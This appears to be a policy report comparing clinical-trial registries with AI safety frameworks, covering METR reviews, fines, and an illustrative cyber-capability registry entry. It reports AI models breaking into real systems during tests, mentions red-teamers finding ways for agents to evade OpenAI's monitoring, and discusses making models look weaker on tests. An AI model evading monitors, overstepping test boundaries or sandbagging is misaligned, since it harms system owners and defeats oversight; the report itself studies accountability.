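A reviewer that assesses several companies at once depends less on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR reported that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A company that withdrew from a joint review like this would be conspicuous, although nothing compels it to stay.

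### Whether reviews have changed conduct

Outside reviewers have most clearly changed what companies write. Anthropic shared drafts of its report with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and revised the report during the review. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later draft.

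Revisions did not always settle the disagreement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to its report. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concludes, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

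There is one good example of an outside review changing what a company did, and the change came before the reviewers had read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts for METR to review in August when they found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic notified those affected and widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then examined. Anthropic found no other case as serious.

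Anthropic might have found the missing set eventually, but it did so in August because of METR's request. Any outside review that requires a company to assemble its records could have the same effect, even if the reviewer is friendly or short of staff.

It is less certain that outside review caused OpenAI to change its practice. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported that a pilot exercise exposed several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's own account, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested the system for three weeks. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid monitoring, and discovered that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors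 all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra, but the Hugging Face incident had already given it a strong reason to do so.

No outside review appears to have delayed or stopped a release. METR agreed in both October and November that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, so the company has not had to decide whether to release a model that a reviewer thought was too dangerous.

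## How far the evidence from trials applies to AI developers

Most trial sponsors meet their duty to post results, which is a small burden. Following the most important rules in AI safety frameworks could set a developer back months and lose it many customers. The trial record is therefore a better guide to whether a developer will publish its test results than to whether it will hold back a model. Some other differences between the two fields make AI developers easier to hold to their commitments.

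### Fewer companies to watch

A departure from an AI safety framework is more likely to attract attention than missing trial results are, if public documents reveal it. Only about a dozen AI developers have published frameworks, so a small group such as the Midas Project can read every revision. Nobody looks closely at most trials. The FDA expected to find most violations through inspections and complaints, according to its *Civil Money Penalties Relating to the ClinicalTrials.gov Data Bank* (2020), and most inspections follow an application to study or sell a product. In March 2026 the agency reminded more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results.

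The small number of AI developers also affects which remedies are likely to work. Trial sponsors often miss a deadline because they forget it or don't know about it, which is one reason reminder emails help. Large AI developers have staff whose job is to apply their safety framework. When such a company departs from its framework, it has probably done so deliberately, so a reminder would achieve little.

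### Tests that are harder to interpret and easier to repeat

A trial can count deaths, but an AI developer has to judge whether success on a set of exercises means that a model could help someone carry out a real attack. Anthropic found its capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage on capabilities that "need more research and threat modeling before they can be measured". This ambiguity weakens the comparison with trials, because a published threshold constrains a developer less if more than one judgment about whether a model has reached it is defensible.

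Tests on AI are also cheap to run. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, makes the case for registering behavioural experiments on AI systems, which cost less and are easier to scale up than experiments on people. A developer can rerun a test many times and report the run it prefers. Suppose a dangerous model has an 80% chance of reaching the threshold in any one run. If the developer runs the test five times, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one makes the model look safe is

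1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

or 67%. The developer has the same kind of freedom as a researcher with 20 outcomes to choose from, but it is looking for a reassuring result.

The low cost of testing a model also helps auditors. A second team with access to the model can repeat a test within days, whereas nobody can repeat a heart trial on the same patients.

### Development out of public view

Researchers can't easily hide a trial, because they need patients, hospitals and an ethics committee's approval. But a developer can train a model and use it internally for months before the public hears of it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that testing before release suits products whose main risk is to the consumer, such as cars, toys and medical devices. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a registry entry that took effect only at release would have come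 too late to cover it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans with a verifying authority, which could screen them automatically. A company caught doing unregistered work could not easily claim a misunderstanding, because avoiding registration would be "itself a flagrant violation". That helps only if someone can discover the unregistered work. As the paper acknowledges, the effects of research are also hard to predict, so a company could register a plan honestly and still produce something dangerous.

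### Nobody with the power to refuse

Journals got thousands of trials registered by refusing to publish unregistered ones, and drug companies must certify that they have met the registry's requirements when they apply to sell a product. In the United States, a developer needs no comparable permission to release a finished model. This difference probably does the most to limit how far the evidence from trials applies to AI developers, because refusal was among the most effective ways to get researchers and companies to comply in medicine.

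China comes closer to having such a gate, because it has an approval process for a registry of generative AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests making approval depend on whether the company has adopted a safety framework and passed tests for dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers first be required to notify the government of large training runs. Regulators might later require evidence that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually require approval in advance, as they do for rocket launches. Companies plan large runs well ahead, so they would have time to file.

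McKernon and colleagues would instead require businesses that use a leading model to check that its developer has registered it. A developer that skipped registration would then lose sales without a regulator having to prove a case.

### Competitors and honest amendments

Trial sponsors' record under FDAAA can't show how companies behave under the kind of competitive pressure AI developers face. A drug company that posts a disappointing result gives its competitors some information, but an AI developer that pauses may lose customers to them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that Google's newest model was taking market share within days of its release in late November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public as meaning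 that the company won't slow the most advanced development alone, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI.

AI developers also have good reasons to change their protocols more often than trial investigators do. A trial outcome such as blood pressure at 12 months means the same thing at the end of the trial as at the beginning. But when Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, its models could do little except chat, and two and a half years later they could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. Because many amendments will be honest, readers can't treat an amendment as a sign of bad faith, and a developer can more easily pass off a convenient change as a necessary one. It therefore matters even more than in a trial what the developer knew about its model when it made the change.

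### What a company gains by breaking a rule

A company that cares only about cost will keep a rule when

*G* < *R* + *p* × *F*

where *G* is what it would gain by breaking the rule, *R* is the cost to its reputation, *p* is the chance of a fine and *F* is the size of the fine.

Take a trial sponsor that hasn't posted its results and could owe about $5.5 million if it ignored a formal Notice for a year past the deadline. Suppose that the FDA, which has never fined anyone under FDAAA, began to fine one in every 3,000 sponsors with overdue results that amount. The expected fine would be

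$5.5 million ÷ 3,000 ≈ $1,800

If, for illustration, preparing the results costs $5,000 in staff time, the sponsor saves money by doing nothing unless the damage to its reputation exceeds $3,200. It could save more by waiting for the Notice and then posting the results within the 30 days allowed.

Yet most sponsors do post their results, so the formula leaves out much of what motivates them. That is encouraging for AI protocols, but posting results is cheap. If the FDA fined one violator in 1,100 the full amount, the expected fine would exceed the $5,000 a sponsor saves by not posting, even if the sponsor had no reputation to protect.

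An AI developer has much more to gain. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the three months to September 30. That is about $185 million a day, so the maximum fine of $1 million for a violation of SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue. Forlini gives OpenAI's revenue as roughly $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, so the same fine equals between ten and eleven minutes of its revenue.

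These comparisons exaggerate the cost of a delay, because a company that holds back one model keeps selling its others. The extra revenue from the new model is a fairer measure. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth* (TickerTrends, 2026) estimated that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $44.5 billion to $50.4 billion in the four weeks around Astra's launch. If Astra caused the whole increase, each day's delay would have cost about $16 million in sales. Even with a certain fine of $1 million, OpenAI would have gained by releasing a day early unless the damage to its reputation exceeded about $15 million.

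The $16 million is a rough upper estimate from a company that sells such data. It measures sales before computing costs and includes some growth that would have happened without Astra. New models don't always raise revenue. OpenAI's revenue was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, despite the release of GPT-6.2.

A delay may also only postpone revenue. If every customer waited a day and then bought the same amount, OpenAI would lose only a day's interest on $16 million, which at 10% a year is less than $5,000. A $1 million fine would then be a strong deterrent if it was sure to be imposed. But if more than about 6% of the delayed sales went permanently to a competitor, OpenAI would lose more from the delay than from the fine. Customers are more likely to switch during a long delay, so fines of this size could make developers finish a test on time but could hardly make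 them wait several months for better safeguards.

Larger fines would help. The European Union's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. If the chance of the full fine were 10%, the expected cost would be $150 million, about the same as nine days of delay at $16 million a day.

The calculation assumes that companies care only about cost. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore justify giving up some profit for safety, but nothing in that description requires them to do so at a particular threshold. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make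 real sacrifices for safety. OpenAI gave up a planned release in 2026 even though a fine seemed unlikely. Companies sometimes do more than the calculation predicts, but nobody knows how much more they would do if it meant losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

### An illustrative registry entry

The entry below shows how a developer could register a threshold for cyberattacks before training a model, with the evidence from medicine and economics that supports each field in the entry. The company, Example AI, and the numbers are imaginary.

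| Field | Illustrative entry | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Every model above a stated size, including coding models and internal versions, tries to take control of 40 fully updated computer systems that the checker has kept secret. It gets one 48-hour attempt at each, without human help and with its refusals switched off. | Only 24% of registered cohort studies fully described their primary outcome, and researchers switched outcomes in about half. |
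| Cut-off | Control of four or more systems. An unfinished test counts as reaching the cut-off. | Economics experiments with complete analysis plans showed less sign of adjusted results. Registration alone made no meaningful difference. |
| Default action | No release, and no use outside isolated systems, until the checker confirms that safeguards block 99% of attacks in a second registered test. | A British funder held back money until reports arrived, and 98% of newer projects had a report published or on the way. |
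| Deadline | Test within 14 days of the end of training, isolation within 24 hours of the result, and publication within 30 days. | More than 90% of sponsors supplied missing results after a warning about a specific trial with a date for a further check. |
| Amendment rule | The registry dates and keeps every version. The company gives its reason and lists any test results it has seen. A looser rule applies only to models whose training starts later. | Only an estimated 4–19% of studies with changed outcomes disclosed a change. |
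| Independent checker | A laboratory chosen by the registry and paid from a levy on all developers. It runs the test, reads the company's logs and publishes its findings. | Giving unpaid peer reviewers the registered outcome made no detectable difference to published papers. |

No trial registry requires that looser rules apply only to later studies, so that part of the amendment rule is only an inference from disputes such as the one over PATHWAY-2.

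Example AI would also have to decide how often it can tolerate a wrong answer. A model that can take control of 10% of systems like those in the test would succeed against four of the 40 on average, but by chance it would succeed against three or fewer 42% of the time. A model that can take control of 20% would score that low only 3% of the time. Lowering the cut-off from four to two would reduce the 42% to 8%, but would also flag about one in five models that can take control of only 2% of such systems. The company would then have decided how to treat a borderline score before it had one, although much of Karnofsky's grey zone would remain because nobody can say exactly how success in the test translates into harm.

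### Comparing the entry with what the company did

Suppose Example AI finishes training a model on March 1. On March 10 the checker reports that the model took control of five systems. On March 12 the company registers a new cut-off of eight, explaining that some of the targets were unrealistically easy. Its logs show that staff went on using the model with open internet access until March 16. An auditor would proceed much as the COMPare team did:

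1. Find the version of the entry in force when training began. The cut-off was four.
2. Check the logs for other test runs. There was one run, within the 14-day limit.
3. Compare the result with the cut-off. The model reached it.
4. Compare the default action with what happened. Isolation was due by March 11 and began on March 16, five days late.
5. Check the amendments. The company declared its change and gave a reason, but the new cut-off can't apply to a model it had already trained.

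The auditor would report one breach, the late isolation. The company may be right about the easy targets, and if so, the new cut-off will improve the test for its next model. Unlike the people who argued over whether OpenAI had halted development of Astra, the auditor would not have to decide what a vague phrase meant.

The auditor would still depend on the logs, and a company could run a model on machines that it left out of them. The auditor could then be misled, as the FDA apparently was by its inspections of trial sponsors.

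### The case against such an entry

A precise entry with costly consequences gives the company a strong reason to make its model look weak. At $16 million a day, holding back a model for 30 days would cost about $490 million, and the model breaking into four systems instead of three could be enough to trigger that delay. Karnofsky felt this pressure under a much vaguer rule.

Without falsifying anything, the company could postpone training on hacking tasks until after the test, or give the checker the model without the tools that make it most effective. It could also stop looking for dangers that have no registry entry. Over time it might know less about its own models than it would have without the rule, which would be worse for safety than an occasional broken promise.

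Medicine has no good remedy that AI developers could adopt. A journal can accept a Registered Report before the results exist, but no one could responsibly promise a developer that it may release a model regardless of the test results.

Having the checker run the test with its own tools would remove some of the opportunity. The choice of default action matters more. Example AI has to isolate its model and prove its safeguards, so it loses little by reaching the cut-off if it builds the safeguards early. OpenAI declared Astra "critical" in roughly those circumstances. But if adequate safeguards were years away, as Anthropic feared with protection against state-backed hackers, Example AI would again gain a great deal from a low score. An entry like this is therefore better suited to safeguards that are expensive but achievable.

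A fixed test can also become outdated. A model might fail against all 40 systems and still be dangerous because it can deceive the people who run them. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly for this reason. Publicity also carries risks. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that a registry could draw attention to hazardous research, and attackers would learn from a published cyber result which models to steal.

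Finally, a developer has little reason to file such an entry voluntarily. It would give critics and prosecutors a specific standard to hold the company to, while competitors with vaguer documents carried on as before. All the leading developers would therefore have to file under the same rules, and the registry would need the power to reject vague or blank entries like many of those filed for trials in 2005.
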